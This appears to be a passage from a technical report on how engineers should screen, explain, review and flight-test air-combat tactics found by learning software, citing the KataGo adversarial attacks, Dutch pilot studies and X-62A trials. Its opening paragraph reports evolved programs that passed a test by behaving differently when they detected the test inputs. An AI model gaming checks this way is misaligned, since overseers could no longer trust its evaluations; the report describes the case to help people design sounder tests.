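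If engineers use screening results to guide the search for tactics, they need to reserve some test conditions and opponents for a final check. Otherwise, the search could produce tactics that pass only by exploiting the tests. Lehman and colleagues describe this problem in an experiment with self-copying computer programs. A researcher tried to remove every mutant that copied itself faster than its parent, testing the mutants separately and always with the same inputs. Programs soon evolved that passed the test by not copying themselves when they received those inputs. Randomising the inputs helped but did not stop them, because a program that used its faster method only half the time still had a 50 per cent chance of passing.

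### Checks for human-machine teams

A team that includes a pilot can fail in ways that a team of software agents cannot. The table gives invented win rates for the example team, first with the decoy manoeuvre and then with the crewed fighter leading the attack.

| Condition | Decoy | Fighter leads |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing goes wrong | 90% | 75% |
| The data link fails at a random moment | 82% | 72% |
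| The link fails just before the shot | 45% | 70% |
| The pilot consents five seconds late | 68% | 71% |
| The pilot swaps the two aircraft's orders | 60% | 73% |
| One uncrewed aircraft fails before the attack | 38% | 66% |

At a closing speed of 600 metres a second, a five-second delay brings the formations three kilometres closer. A link failure just before the shot does more harm, because the uncrewed aircraft then hold their fire.

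A filter that judged tactics by their worst result would discard the decoy. But if the five failures are equally likely, the decoy has the higher average win rate unless something goes wrong in more than 56 per cent of fights. The table also suggests ways to improve the tactic, for example by having the pilot give consent earlier or by planning a role for the fighter if one uncrewed aircraft drops out.

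Software can count what the pilot has to do in a tactic, although it cannot measure the pilot's workload directly. If the pilot has to make six decisions in 20 seconds and each takes four seconds, the tactic needs 24 seconds of attention and is impossible. Three decisions would take 12 seconds and pass this check, although the pilot also needs time to fly the fighter. The estimate of four seconds has to come from real pilots, since a guess that is too low would let through tactics that nobody can carry out.

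Random failures may understate the danger, because an enemy with a jammer can choose when to use it. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play agents in poker and other games while an adversary removed some of their actions. In one family of poker games, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from 2.2 times in a version with 50 states to 4.8 times in a version with 5,531. The agents did not recover with further training. These games are far simpler than air combat, so the ratios do not carry over, but the results are a good reason to have software search for the worst moment to cut the link.

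Two existing methods could help screen candidate tactics automatically. *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025) trains one policy to fly an aircraft and another to disturb it, with each gaining what the other loses. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a quality-diversity search for situations in which a team's policy fails. MADRID does not train an opponent, so it is fast enough to be attractive for a long list of candidates.

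### New opponents and exploitability

A candidate must also be tested against opponents it did not meet during the search. In *Evolutionary Enhanced Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Air Combat* (2026), the algorithm scores its evolved policies against the same pool of opponents it uses for training. This is efficient during a search, but a high score doesn't show how a policy would do against other opponents. The AlphaDogfight Trials were a better test because they matched agents from rival teams, and Pope and colleagues report that the practice fights also included expert human pilots.

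The most demanding new opponent is one that has trained to beat this particular tactic. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, define exploitability as how much the best possible opponent gains above the value of the game, which is the result when both sides play perfectly. In terms of win rates,

exploitability of π = (highest win rate any enemy can achieve against π) − v

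where π is the team's policy and v is that value, expressed as the enemy's win rate. In the earlier example with a direct attack, a decoy and holding back, v is 50 per cent. A team that always uses the decoy loses 80 per cent of its fights to an enemy that holds back, so its exploitability is 30 percentage points. A team that picks among the three at random has an exploitability of zero.

Nobody can calculate the best possible opponent against a tactic in a realistic air battle, so engineers keep the tactic fixed and train an adversary against it. If the adversary wins 70 per cent of the time in a game where it would win 50 per cent if both sides played optimally, the tactic's exploitability is at least 20 points. If the adversary wins only 45 per cent, the tactic may be sound, or the adversary may have needed more training.

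*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applied this test to policies from several training methods in a two-player game, and the adversary learned to beat all of them. The adversary won about 94 per cent of the time even against policies trained in a league, the kind of varied population that Heron Systems used to win the AlphaDogfight Trials.

### The attacks on Go programs

Wang and colleagues showed how large such a weakness can be by training adversaries against a frozen copy of KataGo, a superhuman Go program. The adversaries could see the KataGo network's output for any position but not its weights.

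One adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early, though mainly when KataGo did not look ahead. The researchers added a rule to prevent this, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. They trained another adversary against the repaired program, and it learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture it. This adversary won 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman strength, after training with about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. When KataGo searched 10 million positions per move, the adversary still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

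Human amateurs could beat the adversary at Go. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. The estimate of success that comes with a tactic therefore doesn't protect against this kind of failure. A long record of use doesn't either, because people had played and studied with KataGo since 2019 and apparently never exploited the weakness.

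KataGo's developers began training it on such positions in December 2022, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. After further training, the adversary was winning again, in 47 per cent of games. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* by training new adversaries against each. The table shows how often these adversaries won when the defended program searched a moderate or a very large number of positions per move.

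| Defence | 512 positions | 65,536 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on positions from known attacks | 91% | 56% (a later version) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 81% | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | – | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The adversary that won 81 per cent of games against the second defence won only 4 per cent when the program searched 4,096 positions. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack took few resources. But each defence failed against an adversary trained after the defence was in place.

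A tactic that wins 90 per cent of its fights against its training opponents could have a weakness of the same kind. Engineers should train an adversary against the tactic, correct any weaknesses it exposes, and then train a new adversary against the corrected version. They should report how much computing each adversary needed, because a weakness that takes a month to find is less worrying than one that takes an hour.

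A real enemy would have less access than these adversaries, which could play against the frozen program without limit. The ring-building adversary won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against ELF OpenGo, two other strong programs it had not trained against. Secrecy therefore offers some protection, but a person can sometimes overcome it. A Go expert among the researchers learned the attack from game records and, playing without software, beat a top KataGo bot in more than 90 per cent of games. An enemy might likewise learn how to defeat a tactic by watching it.

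A strict limit on exploitability would remove too many tactics, including the decoy, which is still useful as one of several. Engineers can instead give crews an exploitable tactic with the counter that the adversary found, so they know what to watch for.

### A more detailed simulator

Higher-fidelity simulators are slow, so they come late in the process. If each fight lasts ten minutes and the simulator runs in real time, running 50 candidates 780 times each would take 271 days on one machine or about five and a half days on 50 machines.

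Winning in both simulators is stronger evidence that a tactic is sound if the simulators' errors are unrelated, but it is not confirmation. Suppose that, of 100 candidates, 50 are sound and 50 are artefacts of the original simulator. The new simulator passes 90 per cent of the sound tactics and, if its errors are unrelated to those of the original, might pass only 10 per cent of the artefacts. Then 45 sound tactics and five artefacts pass, so a tactic that passes has a 90 per cent chance of being sound.

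Now suppose both simulators use the same radar model, and an error in that model caused 40 of the 50 artefacts. All 40 pass again, along with one of the other ten. The second test therefore passes 45 sound tactics and 41 artefacts, so a tactic that passes has only a 52 per cent chance of being sound, barely better than before the test.

Separate systems can share a flaw, as the Go programs did. The ring attack worked against several programs from different developers, and Tseng and colleagues found that even a new type of network did not remove the weakness. They suspect the cause is self-play training, which the programs have in common. If engineers had used several of these programs to evaluate a ring position, all of them could have given the same wrong evaluation.

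Engineers can make a second simulator more informative by listing what it shares with the original and replacing those parts one at a time, preferably with models based on measurements from real flights. They should also find out why a tactic fails in the second simulator, because a simulator that is detailed in one area may not be in another. For example, Corbett's simulator has realistic terrain, but a plan that relied on taking cover in buildings would wrongly fail in it. Papasimeon and Benke list measuring the robustness of newly discovered behaviour among the remaining challenges.

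### Grouping near-duplicates

The last filter groups the remaining tactics by what the forces do and keeps one example of each. Grouping them earlier would save computing, but if engineers kept only the highest scorer of 290 decoy tactics and it later turned out to be an artefact, they would lose the other 289 as well. The highest scorer is also the most likely to have been lucky, so it is better to keep the variant that held up best when something went wrong.

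Tactics that look identical in replay can behave differently when the link fails. In one decoy tactic, the left aircraft might turn away by itself at 50 kilometres, while in another it turns at the same distance on the pilot's order. If the link fails before the turn, only the aircraft that turns by itself will still act as a decoy. Grouping software should therefore compare how the tactics behave in the failure tests as well as in normal fights.

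## Expert judgement: how people understand and assess a tactic they did not write

Screening can cut 1,000 candidate tactics to a few dozen, but each of those may still be a policy that nobody can read. Before a pilot can judge one, engineers have to show what it does, when it does it and what would change its behaviour.

### Replays, comparisons and extracted rules

Replays are the easiest material to produce, but the choice of replays affects how a pilot judges the tactic. A pilot who watches ten fights chosen at random has a 35 per cent chance of never seeing an event that occurs in one fight in ten. If engineers show only clean wins, the pilot will never see how the tactic fails.

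Comparing the tactic with the standard one helps the pilot find the fights worth watching. Engineers run both tactics from the same starting positions, using the same random numbers to decide which missiles hit. If the example team won 90 per cent of fights with the decoy and 75 per cent with the fighter-led attack (both figures are invented), 1,000 starting positions might divide like this.

| | Fighter-led attack wins | Fighter-led attack loses |
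|---|---|---|
| Decoy wins | 700 | 200 |
| Decoy loses | 50 | 50 |

The 200 fights that only the decoy wins show what it adds. Experts can learn when not to use it from the 50 fights that only the fighter-led attack wins. If most of those 50 begin with the hostile fighters far apart, the written tactic should list that as an exception.

Engineers can also extract rules from the policy. They record its observations and actions at thousands of moments, then fit a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that reproduces the policy's choices. A short tree might test whether the nearest hostile fighter is within 50 kilometres and, if not, whether a hostile radar has locked on.

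A decision tree can agree with the policy almost all the time and still be useless. If the left aircraft begins its turn in only 2 per cent of the recorded moments, a tree that always outputs "fly on" matches the policy 98 per cent of the time but omits the tactic. Engineers should therefore report agreement at the turns separately. A tree with hundreds of branches may agree with the policy more often, but it would be too complex for any instructor to brief.

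Fuzzy rules, like those in ALPHA, are another readable form. Gorton and colleagues give the example of a rule that an aircraft should jink (swerve suddenly) if an enemy is in pursuit and close. Each condition has a truth value, and the lower value is compared with a threshold. If "in pursuit" is 0.8, "close" is 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the aircraft does not jink, and a pilot can see that distance was the reason.

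Pilots in a debrief naturally ask questions that none of this answers, such as what would have happened if the wingman had turned later. To find out, engineers save the simulation just before the turn, change that one action and run the rest of the fight many times. Suppose the team wins 90 per cent of fights when the left aircraft turns at 50 kilometres, 88 per cent at 45 and 71 per cent at 40. At a closing speed of 600 metres a second, an order that arrives about eight seconds late would lower the win rate by 2 percentage points, and one that arrives about 17 seconds late would lower it by 19.

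### Whether an explanation is true to the policy

Delaying the turn shows how much it matters, but not why the policy makes it. To find out why, engineers change what the policy observes instead of changing its action. If the explanation is that the aircraft turns because a hostile radar has locked on, they delete the lock signal and rerun the fight 100 times. If the aircraft still turns at the same place in 95 of those runs, the explanation is wrong. The altered observations should be possible in a real fight, because a network's response to an impossible combination reveals little.

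Some kinds of explanation cannot be tested this way. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, a study of the chess program AlphaZero, Lisa Schut and colleagues note that researchers often use saliency maps, which highlight the inputs that seem to have influenced a decision. These maps can be incorrect, and they can be so open to interpretation that no observation would prove them wrong.

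An explanation should also help people predict what the aircraft will do in fights they have not seen. Engineers can pause new replays just before the turn and ask pilots what the aircraft will do next. Some pilots get the explanation, some get only earlier replays, and some get a plausible explanation that the engineers know to be false. If pilots given the false explanation are as confident as those given the real one, engineers cannot use confidence to judge whether an explanation is accurate. This matters for DARPA's DISCORD programme, which expects explainable results to foster trust, according to Intelligence Community News.

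Familiar terms may also describe only part of what a network does. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a network that plays chess at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy. In the deeper layers, which contribute more to its strength, accuracy fell to between 50 and 65 per cent. Describing a tactic in terms of decoys and flank attacks could likewise be accurate but miss what makes it win.

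### How Dutch instructors rated machine-written opponents

In *Calculated Moves*, Toubman (2020) had fighter pilots carry out a structured assessment of machine-generated behaviour for simulated opponents in pilot training. The pilots assessed whether the opponents were suitable for training, not whether an air force should copy their tactics.

The machine-written opponents came from dynamic scripting, an algorithm that combines rules from a list and gives more weight to those that help to win. The list contained rules from four sets of behaviour that professionals had written, along with variants such as a 90-degree turn in the opposite direction. Teams of four simulated aircraft learned over 40 fights against one enemy formation and 40 against another, with 1 point for a win and 0 otherwise. Since the algorithm could only recombine human rules and their variants, its opponents were likely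 to resemble the human-written ones.

In early tests, an aircraft using machine-written tactics sometimes switched back and forth between attack and defence when it was attacking one opponent while under attack from another. Toubman thought this might work well against software but was unacceptable in sessions with people, so he changed the algorithm to produce steadier behaviour. This was reasonable for opponents that are supposed to act like pilots, but in a search for new tactics, engineers should measure whether such behaviour wins before they remove it.

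Sixteen serving F-16 pilots of the Royal Netherlands Air Force flew against the opponents in a simulator, in teams of four. A former pilot replaced one of them partway through. They flew eight scenarios in random order, four with human-written opponents and four with machine-written ones, and did not know which were which. Toubman recorded their radio calls and cockpit displays.

Five weapons instructors from another base then rated the recordings, also without knowing who or what had written the behaviour. Toubman had designed the rating form with four former instructor pilots. It asked how often the opponents did each of eight things, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and whether they had tested the pilots' skills, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The designers had wanted to tie each rating to specific, observable events, but could not find events that would fairly represent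 a whole fight.

| The simulated opponents… | Human-written | Machine-written | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced the pilots to change their plan | 3.04 | 3.25 | Equivalent |
| Forced them to change how they used their missiles | 2.07 | 2.33 | Equivalent |
| Came close enough to affect the pilots' choices | 3.18 | 3.92 | Different |
| Threatened the pilots as they fired | 2.26 | 2.71 | Undecided |
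| Responded to the pilots' positions | 3.29 | 3.42 | Equivalent |
| Responded to the area the pilots' missiles could reach | 2.75 | 3.33 | Different |
| Flew in a physically realistic way | 3.82 | 3.70 | Equivalent |
| Behaved intelligently | 2.86 | 2.96 | Equivalent |
| Tested the pilots' skills | 3.81 | 3.63 | Equivalent |

Toubman saw the two clear differences as encouraging, because they suggest that the machine-written opponents were more challenging. In the thesis, Toubman concluded that these opponents were valid for training "to a moderate extent". In a later interview with Militaire Spectator, Toubman made the stronger claim that they were "at least as good" as the handwritten ones.

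The instructors found some of the judgements difficult. They were used to measurable standards, and the form relied on what they called gut feeling. Several said they could not assess how realistically the aircraft flew, and only 42 of the 52 completed forms included an answer to that question. Agreement between the instructors was moderate, at 0.65 on a scale where 1 means perfect consistency.

### Why finding no difference does not show equivalence

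An ordinary statistical test assumes that two groups are the same and measures the evidence against that assumption. Such evidence is hard to find with few ratings, so a researcher who hopes to find no difference is more likely to get that result by asking fewer instructors. Suppose instructors give five ratings to each kind of opponent, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. The test will detect a difference only if the two averages are about 1.3 points apart, which is a third of the scale. If the true gap is one point, the test will miss it about two times in three.

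An equivalence test reverses the starting assumption. It assumes that the gap between the true averages μ_A and μ_B is at least some margin δ, and looks for evidence that it is smaller:

H₀: μ_A − μ_B ≤ −δ or μ_A − μ_B ≥ δ

H₁: −δ < μ_A − μ_B < δ

Toubman used two one-sided tests, one for each half of H₀, and counted a behaviour as equivalent only if both tests were significant. At the usual 5 per cent level, this means the 90 per cent confidence interval for the gap must lie entirely between −δ and δ.

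The result depends heavily on δ. Ideally, instructors would decide in advance how large a gap would matter in training. Toubman had no earlier study to go by and used a published formula, which for these data works out as

δ = 4.58 · s / √N

where s is the standard deviation of the ratings and N is about 26, the average number of ratings for each kind of opponent. The margins ranged from 0.59 points to a full point.

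This choice makes the equivalence test weaker than it looks, because the margin widens when the ratings are noisier or fewer, and a larger gap then counts as equivalent. With about 26 ratings of each kind, the ratings count as equivalent whenever the observed gap is below roughly 1.6 standard errors, while an ordinary test finds a difference above roughly 2.0. The equivalence test is therefore only slightly stricter than failing to find a difference with an ordinary test.

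With a fixed margin of half a point, only three of the nine behaviours would count as equivalent: responding to the pilots' positions, flying realistically and behaving intelligently. A fourth, testing the pilots' skills, would narrowly fail. The 52 ratings also came from only 16 recordings of two teams, so they are less independent than the statistical tests require. The study is reasonable evidence that instructors did not find the machine-written opponents clearly worse, but weak evidence that the two kinds were equally good.

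### Teaching grandmasters from AlphaZero's games

Teaching experts a tactic tests whether they can use it, which they can't show by only rating it. Schut and colleagues tried this with tactics from AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games.

They looked for concepts in the numbers that the program's network computes for each position. At a given position, AlphaZero compares many possible continuations. The researchers took the one it preferred and several it had rejected, and searched for a set of weights v such that

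v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal numbers along the preferred and rejected continuations. Among the solutions, they chose one with as few non-zero weights as possible, so that it would capture a single idea. To find advanced ideas, they used positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

Human players never saw most of the concepts. The researchers first tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero could learn each one. They used a version that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 per cent of the concept's positions, trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. Training it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, as a control, improved its play much less. This stage removed 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The researchers then checked for novelty by testing whether patterns from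 AlphaZero's games reproduced a concept better than patterns from human games, which removed 27.1 per cent of the rest. At those rates, about 17 of every 1,000 concepts would remain.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then studied three or four concepts each. They solved four puzzles per concept, saw AlphaZero's continuations for them, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. They received no names or verbal explanations for the concepts.

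| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from solving 13 of 52 puzzles (25 per cent) to solving 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Their scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two.

Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept because the sample is so small. They also acknowledge that the grandmasters may only have learned to look for stranger moves. The student program had a control that could rule this out, but the paper describes none for the grandmasters. The reported precision is also doubtful. The paper gives an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. If the standard error reflects variation between concepts, it should be at least 0.3, given that scores rose in eight cases and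 fell in two, for a net gain of 11 puzzles.

Even so, the method would suit tactics. For the decoy manoeuvre, pilots could first decide what to do in a dozen simulated situations. Half the pilots would then study replays of the decoy, and the other half would study the same number of replays of standard tactics. Both groups would then decide what to do in new situations, including some where the decoy is the wrong choice. To detect a difference as large as 25 versus 47 per cent, the air force would need about 74 answers from each group, and more in practice because answers from the same pilot tend to be alike.

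Success would show that pilots can learn the tactic, but not that the tactic is good. AlphaZero's moves are a sensible standard for the puzzles because its strength at chess is well established. A tactic from a combat simulator, however, may be an artefact of the simulator.

### Rejecting a sound tactic and accepting a poor one

One of the chess puzzles shows how easily an expert could reject a good idea. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, provoking a pawn advance, and then retreated it to e3. This looks like a wasted move, but the advanced pawn left the black king vulnerable, so White could later sacrifice the queen and keep the better position. Without the pawn advance, the same sacrifice would lose.

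Something similar may have happened in the Dutch study. One instructor, who did not know that software had written the behaviour, found several manoeuvres interesting for training but unrealistic because they brought no direct tactical advantage. Toubman suggests that future software might filter out such manoeuvres. Filtering would be risky in a search for tactics, because a decoy also gives up an immediate advantage for a later one. Engineers could instead test a manoeuvre by rerunning the fights without it and checking whether the win rate falls. Unfamiliarity could also explain part of the dispute over head-on gun attacks in the AlphaDogfight Trials, though the pilots had safety reasons for their rules.

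People can also make the opposite mistake and accept a poor tactic because a machine proposed it. Automation bias means relying too much on automated advice, and algorithm aversion means rejecting it in favour of one's own judgement. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gives an example of algorithm aversion from 1988, when the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after rejecting their combat system's correct identification of it as civilian.

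In the main experiment, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point used the shape of the wings and tail to judge whether aircraft were friendly or hostile. They had seven or ten seconds for each of ten aircraft. After most answers, they received advice from what they believed was an AI system or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. The instructions described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from nine countries.

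The cadets changed their answers in 14 per cent of the trials with advice, compared with 23 per cent for the public. The paper's analysis gives lower rates, 6.5 and 11.6 per cent, but a similar ratio. In that analysis, cadets switched almost twice as often after advice from a well-tested source (8.5 per cent) as after advice from one still in testing (4.6 per cent), and whether the source was an AI system or a person made little difference. The public hardly distinguished between well-tested sources and those still in testing.

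Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated and suggest that military education may help. But the cadets were also much better at the task, identifying 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52 per cent for the public. The public were close to guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. They were also surveyed in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and the cadets had more experience with AI. The cadets were students making quick identifications, so the result may not apply to experienced pilots who spend ten minutes assessing a tactic.

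The cadets followed advice more when it was labelled "extensively tested", even though the researchers had randomised whether the advice was correct, so the label did not make it more reliable. A reviewer who sees that a tactic has passed five filters and wins 90 per cent of its fights may likewise look less carefully for faults. Reviewers should therefore record a first opinion before they see the win rate.

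Better screening could make this problem worse. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer who has just approved 40 good tactics may not examine the next one closely.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct the wrong ones when a correction took extra work, or when they had a favourable view of AI. If a form lets reviewers approve a tactic with one tick but requires a page of reasons to reject it, some poor tactics will pass only because rejecting them takes more work. The report also notes that in aviation and monitoring tasks, people overlook problems that an automated system fails to flag. Reviewers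 could similarly overlook flaws in a tactic if they treat the screening software's list of warnings as complete.

### Four ways to organise a review

An air force can combine several safeguards, since they deal with different errors.

| Design | What it helps with | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Blind review | Keeps opinions about machines out of the verdict | Style may reveal the source |
| Independent panel | Catches faults that one person misses | Members may share the same blind spots |
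| Human proposal first | Shows what people would have done without the machine | Reviewers may defend their own plan |
| Seeded bad tactics | Measures how many faults reviewers catch | Artificial faults may be too easy to spot |

The published accounts of DASH do not mention blind review, which requires human and machine tactics to be in the same format, as in the Dutch study. Organisers can check the blinding by asking reviewers to guess whether a person or a machine wrote each tactic. A reviewer who cannot tell them apart has a 4 per cent chance of guessing correctly for at least 12 of 16 tactics.

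In an independent panel, members write down their verdicts before they talk to one another. The voting rule determines which error is more common. Suppose each of three reviewers catches 70 per cent of bad tactics and wrongly rejects 20 per cent of sound ones, and their mistakes are unrelated. If one vote is enough to reject a tactic, the panel catches 97 per cent of the bad tactics but rejects 49 per cent of the sound ones. If rejection takes two votes, it catches 78 per cent of the bad tactics and rejects 10 per cent of the sound ones. Instructors from the same weapons school tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel should include people from other backgrounds, such as an electronic warfare officer or a pilot who flies uncrewed aircraft.

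Participants in the West Point experiment gave their own answer before they saw the advice, which let the researchers tell when the advice changed someone's mind. All the participants worked in this order, so the experiment cannot show whether answering first reduces automation bias. For tactics, a reviewer would sketch a plan for the scenario before seeing the machine's. This takes time, but the reviewer can use the same sketch for every candidate in that scenario.

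Seeding the review with bad tactics is the only one of these safeguards that measures how well the review works. Engineers might add 20 faulty tactics to 300 real candidates, including a decoy that succeeds only if the pilot consents to the shot in a tenth of a second. If a reviewer catches 14 of the 20, the estimated catch rate is 70 per cent. If the reviewer also rejects 84 real candidates, all of them rightly, the real candidates probably included about 120 bad ones, of which 36 got through. With only 20 seeds, the number that got through could be anywhere from about 11 to 100. Engineers should also add some sound tactics that look odd, because a reviewer who rejects everything unfamiliar would otherwise get a perfect score.

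### Fifty hours of reviewing

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each candidate needs 50 hours to assess 300, and a panel of three needs 150 hours in total. Twenty seeded tactics add more than three hours for each reviewer.

Ten minutes per recording may also be too short. Toubman planned for each instructor to rate 33 recordings in three hours, or about five and a half minutes each. A trial with two weapons instructors showed that this was impossible, so the final plan gave each instructor ten. If ten recordings fill the three hours, each takes 18 minutes, and 300 recordings would take one reviewer 90 hours.

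Grouping the candidates makes better use of expert time. If the 300 fall into 11 groups, three reviewers could each spend an hour on one tactic from every group, which would take 33 hours in total. One of them could use the remaining 17 of the original 50 hours to check 102 other candidates, chosen at random, for ten minutes each. If the software had put ten unusual tactics in the wrong groups, these spot checks would have about a 99 per cent chance of including at least one.

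## Trials with people, in cockpit simulators and in flight

Once the reviewers have accepted the decoy manoeuvre and an engineer has written it down in half a page, crews still have to show that they can fly it. Somebody also has to check that real aircraft, radars and radio links behave as they did in the simulator. Test teams usually do this in stages, so that they can find faults in cheap trials before running dangerous ones.

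### What each stage can settle

| Stage | Doubt it can settle | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots in cockpit simulators | Whether a crew can give the orders in time and follow what the other aircraft are doing | Crews' hours and a simulator with realistic displays |
| One real aircraft with a safety pilot | Whether the software flies a real aircraft as it flew the simulated one | A modified aircraft and months of ground tests |
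| Real aircraft against simulated forces | Whether the behaviour holds up in flight against many kinds of attack | A link between the aircraft and a simulator |
| Several real aircraft | Whether timing, spacing and messages between them hold up | Several aircraft and crews, and a large block of airspace |

Cockpit simulators can measure pilot behaviour that engineers would otherwise have to guess. In the invented figures used earlier, the decoy won 90 per cent of fights when nothing went wrong and 68 per cent when the pilot consented to the shot five seconds late. If real pilots are that late in one fight out of five, the expected win rate falls to about 86 per cent. Engineers can put the measured delays into the simulator and run the search again before anyone flies.

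Money limits flight trials, though public accounts usually give their durations and not their costs. Shield AI, a company that writes software for uncrewed aircraft, flew two Firejet target drones together in 2024. Its president, Brandon Tseng, said that the budget and test objectives had kept the number to two and that it could have been 32, but the flights showed only that the software could handle two.

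Flights are also too few to measure a win rate precisely. In one series of flights over Iowa, described below, a single aircraft flew eight test cases per flight. Telling a 90 per cent win rate from a 75 per cent one takes about 100 fights with each tactic, or 25 such flights in all. Telling 55 per cent from 50 takes 1,560 fights with each tactic, or 390 flights in all. Test teams therefore learn more from a flight by measuring things the simulator's designers had to assume, such as how fast the aircraft really turns or how long a message takes to arrive.

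### Pilots who flew on a machine's cues

Lockheed Martin (2023) describes a direct test of people carrying out behaviour found by software. Pilots from the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory flew two L-29s, small jet trainers that stood in for uncrewed aircraft. Learned agents gave each pilot a heading, a height and a speed to fly. The pilots could stop following these cues if they felt unsafe or if the cues would take the aircraft outside acceptable operating conditions.

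The two jets had to jam a radar to protect a fighter during a simulated attack on a ground target. The agents had trained together by reinforcement learning. Their rewards were sparse, with little shaping, and mostly depended on completing the mission. On the first day, the agents lined up between the fighter and the target within "a very tight tolerance", and the radar never tracked the fighter. The team finished its planned tests in three days, ahead of schedule.

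The position makes sense because a radar is most sensitive in the direction its beam points. A jammer on the line between the radar and the fighter sends noise into the beam when the beam points at the fighter. If the beam is three degrees wide, the jammer has to stay within about 1.3 kilometres of that line when it is 50 kilometres from the radar, and within about 260 metres when it is 10 kilometres away. It has to do this while both it and the line are moving.

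The trial is good evidence that pilots can fly learned team behaviour in real aircraft, at least when software tells them where to go. But the pilots only had to follow cues, as an autopilot would. They didn't need to know why the agent gave a particular heading or what its next instruction would be, so the trial does not show that they could have flown the same tactic from a briefing. The researchers could easily have tested this by turning off the cues on the last day and asking the pilots to protect the fighter again.

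It is also unclear how much the search contributed. Electronic warfare crews would probably recognise the position, and an engineer could have written "stay on the line between the radar and the fighter" as a rule. Lockheed Martin reports no comparison with such a rule, no number of runs, and no count of how often a pilot stopped following the cues. Sparse rewards remove some of the designers' influence, but a search that uses them can still settle on a mediocre solution. They therefore do not ensure "the best possible tactics", despite the company's claim.

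### From a virtual opponent to two real ones

In the next trials, the software flew the jets itself. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates AI For Air-To-Air Tactical Intercepts* (2024) reports that an agent sent heading, speed and height commands to a real L-29 as it fought a virtual opponent. Teams can try dangerous situations safely this way because nobody can collide with a virtual aircraft. The eight cases in each flight included head-on fights, approaches from other angles, supporting a missile after launch and escaping from one.

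Tom Schnell, who runs the Iowa laboratory, said that the complete system performed even better in flight than in simulation. The difference means that the simulator was inaccurate in some way. Unless the engineers know why the real aircraft did better, they can't tell whether the same error will make the next tactic do worse in flight.

Later that year the team moved to tests with several aircraft. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Demonstrates Airborne Battle Management Of AI-Controlled Aircraft* (2024) describes the first of these air-to-air tests in which a person directed the agents in real time. This "battle manager" flew in an L-39 jet and used a touchscreen to assign targets to two L-29s, which then worked together, using simulated weapons, against two mock enemy jets. Pilots stayed aboard the L-29s for safety, according to Aviation Today (2024).

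This setup is close to the example team, with one person directing two aircraft against two opponents. Lockheed Martin says the L-29s defeated the enemy jets, but it doesn't say how many fights they flew or how they won. A reader can therefore conclude that the parts worked together but cannot judge the tactics.

### The X-62A dogfights

The best-known flights took place under DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which took the work of the AlphaDogfight Trials from the simulator to a real fighter. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that agents first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. The team had made 21 test flights by September 2023, according to DefenseScoop (2024). That month, the X-62A flew dogfights against a human-piloted F-16.

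These fights also built up gradually. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the X-62A began with defensive manoeuvres and then moved on to attacks, including nose-to-nose passes. The two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the distance between them in a little over a second.

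The champion of the AlphaDogfight Trials had passed within 100 feet of its opponents. The Washington Times (2024) notes that the agent in the simulator had not yet been trained to follow pilots' safety rules. For the real flights, engineers wrote safety algorithms for the AI pilot, and DARPA says the X-62A never broke the human norms for safe flight (Breaking Defense, 2024). DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory did not disclose who won. The dogfights are therefore strong evidence that learned software can fight at close range and follow the rules, but they provide little evidence of whether it fought well.

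The software also kept changing. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily and reprogrammed the aircraft overnight. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. This improves an agent quickly, but each day's flights are only partial evidence about the next day's version. For validation, the engineers would have to freeze one version and fly all the final tests with it.

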